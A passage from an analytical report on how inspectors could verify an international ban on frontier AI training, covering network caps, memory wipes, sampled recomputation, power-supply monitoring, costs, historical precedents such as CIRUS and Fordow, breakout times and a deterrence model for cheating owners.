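The penalty would be smaller for smaller models. A single rack could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months, so a cap on traffic between racks could not enforce that ceiling by itself. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also warns that network limits might do little to slow reinforcement learning.

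### Wiping memory

Training builds on the changes made in earlier steps. If the operator regularly erases everything in a rack and reloads an approved model, those changes are lost.

Inspectors would want proof that the memory was empty. They can have the operator fill it with numbers that the inspectors know how to calculate, then ask for the numbers at randomly chosen locations. The deadline for each answer is too short for the machine to recalculate the number, so if it returns the correct numbers in time, its memory must hold those numbers and almost nothing else.

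*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the first trials, in which the engineering company Amodo Design took about 95 minutes to fill a one-terabyte disk. The disk was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged less than 200. At that speed, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks would take about a day. Scaling up from a test on H200 chips, Amodo estimates that one tray in a rack would take 43 minutes without the disks.

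A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3 percent of the machine's time, while a day-long wipe once a week would take up 14 percent. Moving the disks out of the racks would therefore help a lot, and Amodo plans to study how a data center could do that. The operator would also need a fast, supervised connection to a store of approved models, because reloading a 500-gigabyte model at 10 megabytes a second would take nearly 14 hours.

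### Repeating a sample of the work

Network caps and memory wipes make training difficult, but they don't reveal what the chips actually did. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, proposes recording all the traffic and checking some of it later:

1. A device on the network cable calculates a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short code that changes if even one bit of the data changes.
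2. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data center.
4. Those computers repeat the work with the approved model. They report only whether the results match and, if not, which records failed.

The inspectors need to check surprisingly few records. If an owner misreports a fraction p of them and inspectors check n at random, then:

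chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,000 records gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching the owner, whether the data center produces a million records or a trillion. If each record is a 1,000-token answer, the checks cover 3 million tokens, which one GB200 rack could generate in about half a minute.

In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 0.1 percent of the computing equals 100 chips running full time, which in a year could do about three times the training that the MIRI draft's ceiling allows. But inspectors could repeat the 3,000 checks every month, and an owner who kept cheating at that rate would almost certainly be caught within the year.

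The method works only if a computer can reproduce the original answer exactly. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips may change the order depending on how many requests they are processing together.

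Cankaya argues that an owner can solve this by recording the hardware, the software and the number of requests in each batch. Operators can also run software that always adds numbers in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this slows its work by about 5 percent, and DeepSeek reports a minimal slowdown. Every later software update would have to preserve this behavior.

A matching result proves that the approved model wrote the answer. Software in the sealed computers could also scan the sampled conversations for banned uses, such as agents doing prohibited AI research. None of the other checks could do that. But the software would sometimes have to guess a customer's purpose, and nobody knows how reliable it would be when customers tried to mislead it.

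*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a test that would not show the inspectors' computers any conversations or model weights. It relies on the fact that each answer depends on a fixed model, a fairly short prompt and a small amount of computing. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, while a model trained on a trillion tokens depends on a million times as much text. An owner could therefore show that every output came from a limited amount of data and computing, without revealing the data or the program. The paper argues that no frontier training run could pass such a test, even if the run were designed to defeat it.

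Cryptography may eventually offer similar privacy. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a calculation on 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. The calculation itself would take less than a second. Still, 28 A100s could produce 3,000 proofs in a day, so the method is practical for small models if inspectors check only a sample of calculations. Researchers still have to make the proofs match the way AI chips round numbers.

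The chip could also sign a statement identifying the model that produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that providers could offer this within two or three years, although Anthropic and OpenAI do not yet document such a service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less optimistic, because the secure mode on current GPUs does not work across several chips, and the largest models need many. A national regulator might accept a chip's signature once the feature works. China probably wouldn't accept one from an American chip, so Cankaya avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust.

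### Measuring the power supply

Power meters do not read customer data. In a large training run, the chips pause to exchange results about once a second, and their power use falls by roughly 30 percent each time. Power use also varies during inference, but usually without a steady rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a data center's main supply could pick up that rhythm. They simulated five-minute recordings from a data center that had declared only inference as its main work, and wrote software that could follow the rhythm as it sped up or slowed down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the recordings that contained no training run. The meter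 needs to take only two readings a second.

A 1 percent error rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at each site, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the readings into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. The most effective of several ways they tried to hide training concealed it in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of runs hidden this way within a day. In small experiments, training an equally good model while hiding it also took 93 to 267 percent more computing.

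These detection rates come from simulated data, and the researchers have not checked their model of inference against a real data center. The rhythm that the meter detects also doesn't prove a treaty violation, because permitted fine-tuning has a similar rhythm and the meter cannot easily tell how large a run is. The meter would therefore suit a site where no training is allowed better than one where small runs are allowed.

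In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported an experiment on a real chip. Kimpson clamped a sensor around a power cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software learned the patterns of three permitted activities (writing answers, reading prompts and waiting) from data that included no examples of training, and then flagged anything else.

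The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden in work declared as inference, typically after about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false-alarm rate would be unmanageable in a large data center. A one-gigawatt site with 550,000 chips would have more than 60,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a much lower rate or a sensor that could watch many chips at once, which Kimpson did not test. The experiment also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights.

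The monitor needs good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson used a short recording from a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Faulty recordings can also stop it from detecting training, without any warning. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with real training.

### What inspection would cost the owner

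The example here is a gigawatt of data center capacity that brings in $8.5 billion a year, just enough to cover its full cost. The equipment figure below uses Cankaya's target that inspection equipment should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

| Source of the cost | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible computing | 5% of output | $425 million |
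| A 43-minute memory wipe every day | 3% of output | $255 million |
| Inspection equipment, paid off over five years at 8% interest | 1–10% of the price of the hardware | $60–600 million |
| Total | | $0.7–1.3 billion |

Lost output and equipment together cost 9 to 15 percent of revenue. But an owner with idle machines after a ban could use them to replace the lost output at almost no cost, leaving only the equipment to pay for.

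Delay could cost more, because the MIRI draft would keep chips off until inspectors had checked them. Each month of waiting would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt cluster about $630 million in capital costs alone. Inspectors would probably start with network caps and power meters, since both use ordinary equipment, and start recording traffic later. The equipment would still need testing first.

The owners would be counting on agents to fill their machines, but agents would run inefficiently under Lucid Computing's design, which would send each request to a randomly chosen pod so that pods could not easily work together. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens to its record of the task. If the same rack handles them all, it can keep a cache and read each token only once, for a total of 100,000. If each request goes to a new rack, that rack has to read the whole record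 again, and the total rises to about 5 million. Copying a cache of 5 billion bytes to each new rack instead would take 40 seconds per request.

Lucid expects developers to need only modest changes to their systems, which seems optimistic for agents, whose web searches and computer code would have to run outside the pods. The company concedes that the design would be much more disruptive for fine-tuning and for researchers who write their own low-level software. Owners would probably have to do permitted fine-tuning on separate machines that are inspected differently.

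Customers would notice the recording more than any other measure. Cankaya and colleagues would require the owner to keep the data behind every hash for as long as the treaty demanded. Text is cheap to store. At about 2 megabytes a second for each rack, a one-gigawatt data center would produce some 1.4 million gigabytes a day, and the disks might cost $10 million a year. But a hospital or law firm may insist that its provider delete its conversations immediately, which the provider could not promise. The owner could offer those customers a site that relied on network caps, wipes and power meters instead of recording, if the inspectors accepted the weaker evidence.

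Developers would also worry about losing trade secrets. At 1,000 bits a second, a leak would take about 250 years to transmit a trillion-byte model, but only 80 seconds to transmit 10,000 bytes, which is enough to describe a new training method. Cankaya would therefore have each side's own computers repeat the checks, and release a result only if the computers agreed. The owner would see a copy of everything that left the room.

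A check could fail because of a faulty chip or a software bug rather than cheating. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate failures, and owners would want to know whether their machines could keep running in the meantime. If every unexplained error shut down a site, lenders would have to treat inspection as a risk to the owner's income.

### Checking scientific work

Scientists who use a chatbot or a coding agent would be easy to accommodate, because the data center is still doing inference. Physical simulation is much harder to inspect. The chips in a large simulation calculate one time step, exchange results with their neighbors and start the next, so a network cap or a power meter may not distinguish the work from training.

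The climate model ICON, for example, divides the atmosphere into about 330 million columns of air when each is 1.25 kilometers wide. If 20,480 chips shared the work, a rack of 72 would handle about 1.1 million columns, with about 4,300 of them along the edges of its patch. If each edge column has 90 layers and the rack sends ten 8-byte numbers for each layer, it would send about 31 megabytes per time step. With steps that each cover ten seconds of weather, the rack would need to send about 450 megabytes a second to match the speed ICON reached in 2025. A cap of 10 megabytes a second would make the simulation about 45 times slower, and Lucid's looser cap would make it almost four times slower.

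In Kimpson's experiment with power measurements, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. The software is supposed to flag anything undeclared, but its scores could not separate that work from training, so inspectors would have to record every permitted program in advance. A weather center that runs the same forecast every day could manage this, but a university with hundreds of users who keep changing their programs probably couldn't.

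Repeating a sample of the work is more adaptable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists rules inspectors could apply when they repeat a calculation. Some are specific to training or inference, but the basic requirement that the new results match the recorded values can apply to any kind of work. In the climate example, inspectors could recalculate a few time steps for one patch of the atmosphere.

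To check scientific work, inspectors would have to record traffic between racks as well as traffic leaving the site. At 450 megabytes a second, each rack would produce about 39 terabytes a day, roughly 200 times as much as a rack that handles text. Inspectors would also need to understand the programs. For inference, they can keep a list of approved models and software, but scientists constantly write new programs. If inspectors rerun a program and get the same result, that proves it ran as declared, but the program could still have done training. No automatic test can classify every program correctly, and drug companies might refuse to let inspectors examine programs that contain unpublished research.

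Some scientific work involves training AI models. A weather center that retrained the forecasting model GraphCast would set off an alarm designed to flag anything other than inference, even if the center had permission. Inspectors would need to know when the run was due, which chips it would use and how much computing it should take, and then check that nothing else ran alongside it.

It may be simplest to do simulation and permitted training at a few separate sites with inspectors on the premises. These sites could use older H100s, which suit simulation better than the newest chips do. A few sites might be enough because scientists can spend little on extra computing. But the sites would keep the hardware and fast networks needed for training, so they would need the closest supervision. Most other owners would find it easier to satisfy inspectors by agreeing to do only inference, even if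 that meant turning away scientific customers.

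## Have permitted-use rules held elsewhere, and would these?

Inspectors can report violations by owners but cannot enforce the rules, so whether a training ban would last also depends on how fast a cluster could return to training and what its owner and government would gain or lose if it did. Governments have tried comparable rules on a reactor, an enrichment plant, chemical factories, cryptocurrency miners and AI chips, with very mixed results.

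### India's "peaceful" reactor

On April 28, 1956, Canada agreed to help India build a research reactor as foreign aid. Under the agreement, Canada paid for the design and manufacture and trained the staff, while India provided the site and local labor and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes (*CIRUS Reactor*, 1956). The United States supplied heavy water, a liquid the reactor needed, on a similar promise.

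CIRUS started up in 1960. Reactors of its type turn some of their uranium fuel into plutonium, which can power a bomb. Firstpost, drawing on declassified American documents, reports an estimate that India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, about twice the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. A separate plant at the same site extracted the plutonium from used fuel, and India used some of it in a nuclear test on May 18, 1974.

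India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and therefore within the rules. The United States had told India in 1970 that it rejected this reading, but the agreement was already 14 years old. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) noted that India did not share the American interpretation. Schneider did not accuse Indian officials of lying, since they had openly said they were studying such explosions.

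Canada had few ways to check what India was doing. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), Canadian officials stopped getting figures on India's plutonium production in about 1970, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau then warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in a nuclear device. American intelligence estimated in August 1972 that India could have a device "within a few days to a year" of deciding to make one. After the test, Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union replaced it as a supplier. CIRUS kept running until 2010, according to the Archive.

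### Iran's Fordow plant

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, Iran. It uses groups of linked centrifuges, called cascades, to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran promised to turn Fordow into a research center and not to enrich uranium there for 15 years.

*Annex I* of the deal, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), let Iran keep 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow in six cascades. Iran and Russia would modify two cascades to make stable isotopes for uses such as medicine. Two would sit idle, and two would keep spinning without uranium until the conversion was finished. Inspectors could visit every day. The terms were much stricter for an unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium. Iran had to remove the reactor vessel and fill its openings with concrete.

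Russian specialists started work on the Fordow cascades in 2017, but traces of uranium delayed them, according to Daily Sabah (2019). In May 2018 the United States left the deal and restored sanctions. A year later Iran began to break its commitments one at a time. *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal* (Davenport, 2019) describes Fordow as the fourth step.

President Hassan Rouhani announced on November 5, 2019 that Iran would resume enrichment. The next day, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors confirmed that Iran had connected a cylinder of uranium gas to the two cascades that had been spinning since January 2016, according to the agency's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019). Iran began enriching on November 9, four days after the announcement.

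The inspectors saw Iran return to enrichment at Fordow, and Iran had even asked them to come, but they had no power to stop it. The return to enrichment also ended the permitted work. World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran* reports that Russia suspended its project because Iran was feeding uranium into cascades in the same room. By 2022 Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025, and Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

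### Chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gave countries ten years to destroy the plants where they had made chemical weapons. Article V lets a country convert a plant to civilian work instead, but only "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The country must destroy the plant's specialized equipment. The converted plant must be no easier to convert to weapons production than an ordinary chemical factory, and inspectors keep their access for at least ten years after conversion.

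Countries declared 97 plants, destroyed 74 and converted the other 23, most of which were in Russia. No converted plant is known to have gone back to making weapons. The civilian work did not always pay. The Khimprom works in Volgograd, which had made nerve agents for the Soviet army, later went bankrupt. Libya got permission in 2004 to turn its Rabta plant into a medicine factory, but the project fell years behind schedule.

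This is the best record of the five, but it covers only declared plants. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed, and Britain blamed the Russian state. A government that wants to cheat may follow the rules at its converted plants and do the forbidden work elsewhere.

### China's ban on mining

In May 2021 China's government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and in September it banned mining. Bitcoin mining chips can't do anything else, so their owners had no permitted work to switch to. Many shipped their machines to the United States or Kazakhstan.

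Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China had 46 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining in April 2021, none in July and August, and 22 percent in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much in a month. The researchers suspected that many had kept mining and used foreign internet addresses to hide their location until they felt safe.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share of Bitcoin mining was about 14 percent, helped by cheap electricity and spare data center capacity. Miners in China were doing about twice as much computing as before the ban, despite their smaller share, because the whole Bitcoin network had grown roughly sevenfold since April 2021.

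### Nvidia's H20

The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just within them. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but a fifth more memory bandwidth, so it is poor at pretraining and good at inference. Chinese companies bought roughly a million H20s in 2024. Orders rose again in early 2025, when Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance needed chips to run DeepSeek's models.

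Most H20s were therefore probably used for inference, which suits them, but some were not. The Institute for Progress reported in April 2025 that Tencent had put H20s in a facility it used to train a large model. The chips are also well suited to reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference. Large numbers of slow chips can still do a lot of training. A cluster of 100,000 H20s would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours, compared with 2.8 hours for the same number of H100s.

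The H20 is an imperfect test because the American rules mainly restricted what Nvidia could sell, not what buyers did afterward. The rules also changed quickly. The United States blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20.

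### What made the difference

| Case | Change to the equipment | Inspection | Did permitted work pay? | Return to forbidden work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS | None | Minimal | It supported research, not profit | Nuclear test 14 years after startup |
| Fordow | Partial, with two cascades left spinning | Daily if requested | No, the conversion was never finished | Four days after the announcement |
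| Chemical plants | Specialized equipment destroyed | At least ten years after conversion | Sometimes | None known at converted plants |
| Bitcoin mining in China | None | Local crackdowns | There was none | Within months, if miners ever stopped |
| H20 | Arithmetic speed cut by 85 percent | None of note | Yes | Some training from early on |

Only the chemical plants combined a thorough physical change with long inspection, and only they have a clean record. But five cases are too few to separate one cause from another. The chemical plants also had the advantage that no company could make money by going back to nerve agents, whereas a data center owner might make a great deal from a better model.

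Fordow suggests that inspection does little good if nobody is ready to respond. It also shows that a country may stop complying when the benefits of compliance disappear. Iran had agreed to the limits in exchange for sanctions relief, and Rouhani offered to return to compliance if Iran could sell its oil and metals and use foreign banks again.

CIRUS is the closest match for disputes over what counts as training. India said its explosion was peaceful. Similarly, a data center owner could stockpile model-written training data, or rent agents to AI researchers, and truthfully say that its chips only do inference. The forbidden step could happen at another site, as it did in India.

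### How quickly a cluster could resume training

Breakout time at a cluster depends mostly on its network. If the network between racks is still in place, the operator can stop serving customers, load its training software and begin a run within hours or days. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after the incident that led to its second pause in 2026, and much of that time went to safety checks rather than technical preparation.

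Suppose inspectors have removed the network from a cluster of 100,000 chips and stored the parts nearby. A large network needs about three cables per chip, or 300,000 in all. If a technician takes ten minutes to connect and test each one, reconnecting the network takes 50,000 hours of work, which 200 technicians working eight-hour days could finish in about a month. Nvidia says that when xAI first built Colossus, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, which suggests a similar time.

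If the treaty required the owner to destroy the network, the owner would have to buy a new one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of an entire frontier data center so far took about 4 months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take 12 months. Replacing only the network should take no longer, if someone is willing to sell the owner the parts.

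The operator must then do the training. At half their top speed, 100,000 H100s take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more compute than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

| State of the cluster | Time to resume large-scale training | Time to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Network in place | Hours to days | About 2 weeks |
| Network removed but stored nearby | 3 weeks to a month | 5 to 6 weeks |
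| Network destroyed, replacements for sale | Up to 4 to 12 months | Up to 4 to 12 months, plus 12 days |
| Chips and chip factories gone | A decade or more | A decade or more |

The estimate in the last row comes from Scher and colleagues. The others are rough. They are too long in one respect, because an owner could start from an existing model and improve it with reinforcement learning, which needs much less traffic between racks. But they are also too short in another, because teams that had trained nothing large for ten years would make mistakes and would have lost some of their best engineers.

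A cluster with its network switched off but still in place resembles the centrifuge cascades left spinning at Fordow. Governments would have about two weeks to notice, agree on a response and carry it out, which is too little time for sanctions to work. Even six weeks is short, so removing the network would mainly help if governments had decided on a response in advance or could shut the chips down remotely.

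### When cheating pays

For an owner who thinks about money, the choice to comply can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance of getting caught, G the gain from cheating, L the penalty, and V the future profit from permitted work, which an owner loses if caught. Cheating then brings in G + V with probability 1 − p, and costs L with probability p. Complying brings in V for certain. The owner does better to comply if:

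p(V + L) > (1 − p)G

This means that p must be greater than G ÷ (G + V + L).

Take the gigawatt site from earlier, where the owner sells half the capacity at $1 per million tokens and has $3.3 billion a year left after running costs. Over five years that income is worth about $13 billion today. Suppose the penalty is $5 billion and a secretly trained model would be worth $40 billion. (Both figures are invented.)

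| What permitted work brings in | V | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 89% |
| Half the capacity sold at $1 | $13 billion | 69% |
| Enough to recover the full cost of the site | $30 billion | 53% |

Inspectors could plausibly reach the lower figures. A 10 percent chance each month of catching an owner who keeps cheating amounts to a 72 percent chance over a year. That would deter the owner who sells half the capacity but not one whose machines sit idle, so profitable permitted work can make up for imperfect inspection.

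A larger penalty would have the same effect, but only up to the amount the company can pay, and an owner deep in debt may have little to lose. The neocloud in the earlier example owes $27 billion on a site now worth $13 billion, so all the future income in effect belongs to its lenders. For the shareholders, V is close to zero, and a secret training run might look like their only chance to get any money back. The lenders would have a stake in compliance instead, so a treaty could make them responsible for monitoring their borrowers. Prison terms for executives would also deter violations that fines no longer could.

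Governments may value a stronger model far more than any company would. If a government believes one would bring $1 trillion in military and economic advantage, $13 billion of income from permitted uses lowers the chance of detection needed to deter it only from 99.5 to 98.2 percent. Letting data center owners earn that income would therefore barely affect whether the government breaks the rules.

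A lower estimate of G might affect it. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher pointed out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that believed this would see no gain in cheating, but one that trusted its own engineers to control the system might see an even larger gain, because its rivals had stopped.

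The inequality also fits the older cases fairly well. When the United States restored sanctions, Iran lost most of its V and had less to fear from breaking the deal. India faced a small L because it had another supplier. China's miners had no V, and their scattered sites were hard to find.

### How permitted work could weaken a ban

The income that gives owners a reason to comply also keeps them able to train AI models. It would pay for maintaining chips and replacing those that wore out, for staff who know how to run huge clusters, and for lobbyists.

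The industry is much larger than any that governments have restricted in this way. Scher compares it with the market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which was worth around $10 billion when countries agreed in 1987 to limit them. Nvidia's data center sales alone were running at about 36 times that in mid-2026. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever conditions would relax the limits, even if the underlying danger remained.

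Chipmakers would lobby to end the limits, but an owner of existing machines benefits if nobody may build new ones, and a leading developer benefits if rivals can't train a better model. Finke warns that some interests might fight to keep an agreement in force after AI had become safe to develop. Income from permitted work could therefore help a ban survive if owners earned more with it than they expected to earn without it, though few would have believed that at 2026 prices.

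Davidson argues in his essay on Plan A that if the ban fails, a stock of chips that had kept growing during the deal would make any later race to superintelligence faster and more dangerous. But researchers would have spent those years learning how to control AI, so the race would start from a safer position. Which effect is larger depends on how much safety research gets done during the ban, and the permitted work need not include any.

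### Convert, scrap or hurry

Scher and colleagues would keep the chips running. They are optimistic that good verification, with the political will to enforce it, would be enough to stop a country that broke the rules. They compare their plan with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power if they agree not to build weapons. The CIRUS reactor shows the risk in that bargain, although it came before the treaty and had far weaker inspections.

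Scrapping the chips is safer if the main danger is a great power that decides to leave the treaty. Lost rents wouldn't deter such a country, but a breakout time of ten years would give other countries time to respond. The Arak reactor, whose vessel had been filled with concrete, still hadn't started up when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than five years after Fordow resumed enrichment. But owners and their lenders would fight a scrapping order much harder, and countries that wanted to keep today's AI might refuse to sign, which would leave them unrestricted.

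If the main danger is a company that cheats secretly, conversion looks better. An owner with a profitable business is easier to deter, and machines are easier to watch in a known, working data center than after a desperate owner has sold or hidden them. China's experience supports this, since Bitcoin-mining machines with no legal use kept running in secret.

Astral Codex Ten argues instead that any such deal will eventually fail and that the parties should use it while it lasts. Russia stopped participating in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran deal after little more than two years. Hidden chips would also become more dangerous with time. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that a country that hid 1.5 percent of its computing would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence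 explosion with it, and better algorithms might eventually let a university's computers train a dangerous model. The post therefore recommends planning to get what everyone needs from the deal within a decade or two.

The AI Futures Project's own estimate is that Plan A has a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious damage in ten years. If the yearly risk stays constant, Plan A has a 27 percent chance of lasting 20 years intact and a 14 percent chance of lasting 30. The MIRI draft might have to last that long. Some agreements do better, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is almost 30 years old, but it would be unwise to plan on such a record for a technology worth this much money. Governments that kept the chips would therefore have good reason to use a large share of them for safety research from the first year, when the deal was most likely to be intact.

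### Terms that could slow drift

An AI cluster cannot meet the standard in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the chips that run a model can also train one. A treaty could still require owners to remove the network equipment between racks and send it to another country or a guarded store. Iran did something similar under the Iran deal when it moved its surplus centrifuges from Fordow to a monitored hall at Natanz. Moving the network equipment off site would cost owners of inference sites little and would lengthen breakout time from days to weeks.

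Replacement chips could go further. In the earlier example, a rack writing answers for 1,000 users needed only 29 percent of its arithmetic speed. If new chips had 30 percent of today's arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth, they could write answers almost as fast, though they would read long prompts more slowly. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 of them would take 39 days instead of 12. Owners would need about five years to replace all their machines, and the H20's history suggests that chipmakers would press for faster versions during that time.

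Limits on the number of new chips would matter more over time. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year for three years, a country that then left the treaty could do in one day the training that would have taken 18 days at the start. A limit would also raise V for existing owners by keeping rents higher, though customers would pay more for inference.

The treaty would also need rules, agreed in advance, for settling disputes about permitted work. The United States explained what it meant by "peaceful" 14 years too late. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, each power could threaten to destroy the other's data centers. A critic of the plan argues that radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of dangerous AI research may be the conflicting opinions of a panel of experts. A threat that large is hard to believe in a dispute over one training method, so governments would need to agree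 on smaller steps, such as suspending one site for a month.

The benefits of compliance should not depend on one government either. Iran lost the sanctions relief it wanted when a single country changed its policy. If idle clusters relied on public purchase guarantees, several governments could pay into a common fund several years ahead, so that none of them could cancel the payments alone.

Finke reviewed eight earlier treaties or groups of treaties, covering weapons and the environment, and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the countries could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two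 years or end it. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

He bases the four-month notice period on how fast an outsider could build a data center, so that members would have time to stay ahead. That is several times longer than members with intact clusters would need to resume training. The notice would give other governments a useful warning only if the country giving it were willing to wait before it resumed training.

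A fixed term also has a weakness that Finke acknowledges. Developers who expect the limits to end could spend the last year preparing, and opponents of the limits would know exactly when to apply pressure. In the worked example, an owner with only one year of permitted income left has a V of about $3 billion, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 69 to 83 percent. The gain from cheating would probably shrink too, since the owner could soon train legally. Governments could strengthen the deterrent by barring anyone caught cheating from training after the limits were relaxed. If that ban cost an owner another $20 billion, the necessary chance would fall to 59 percent.
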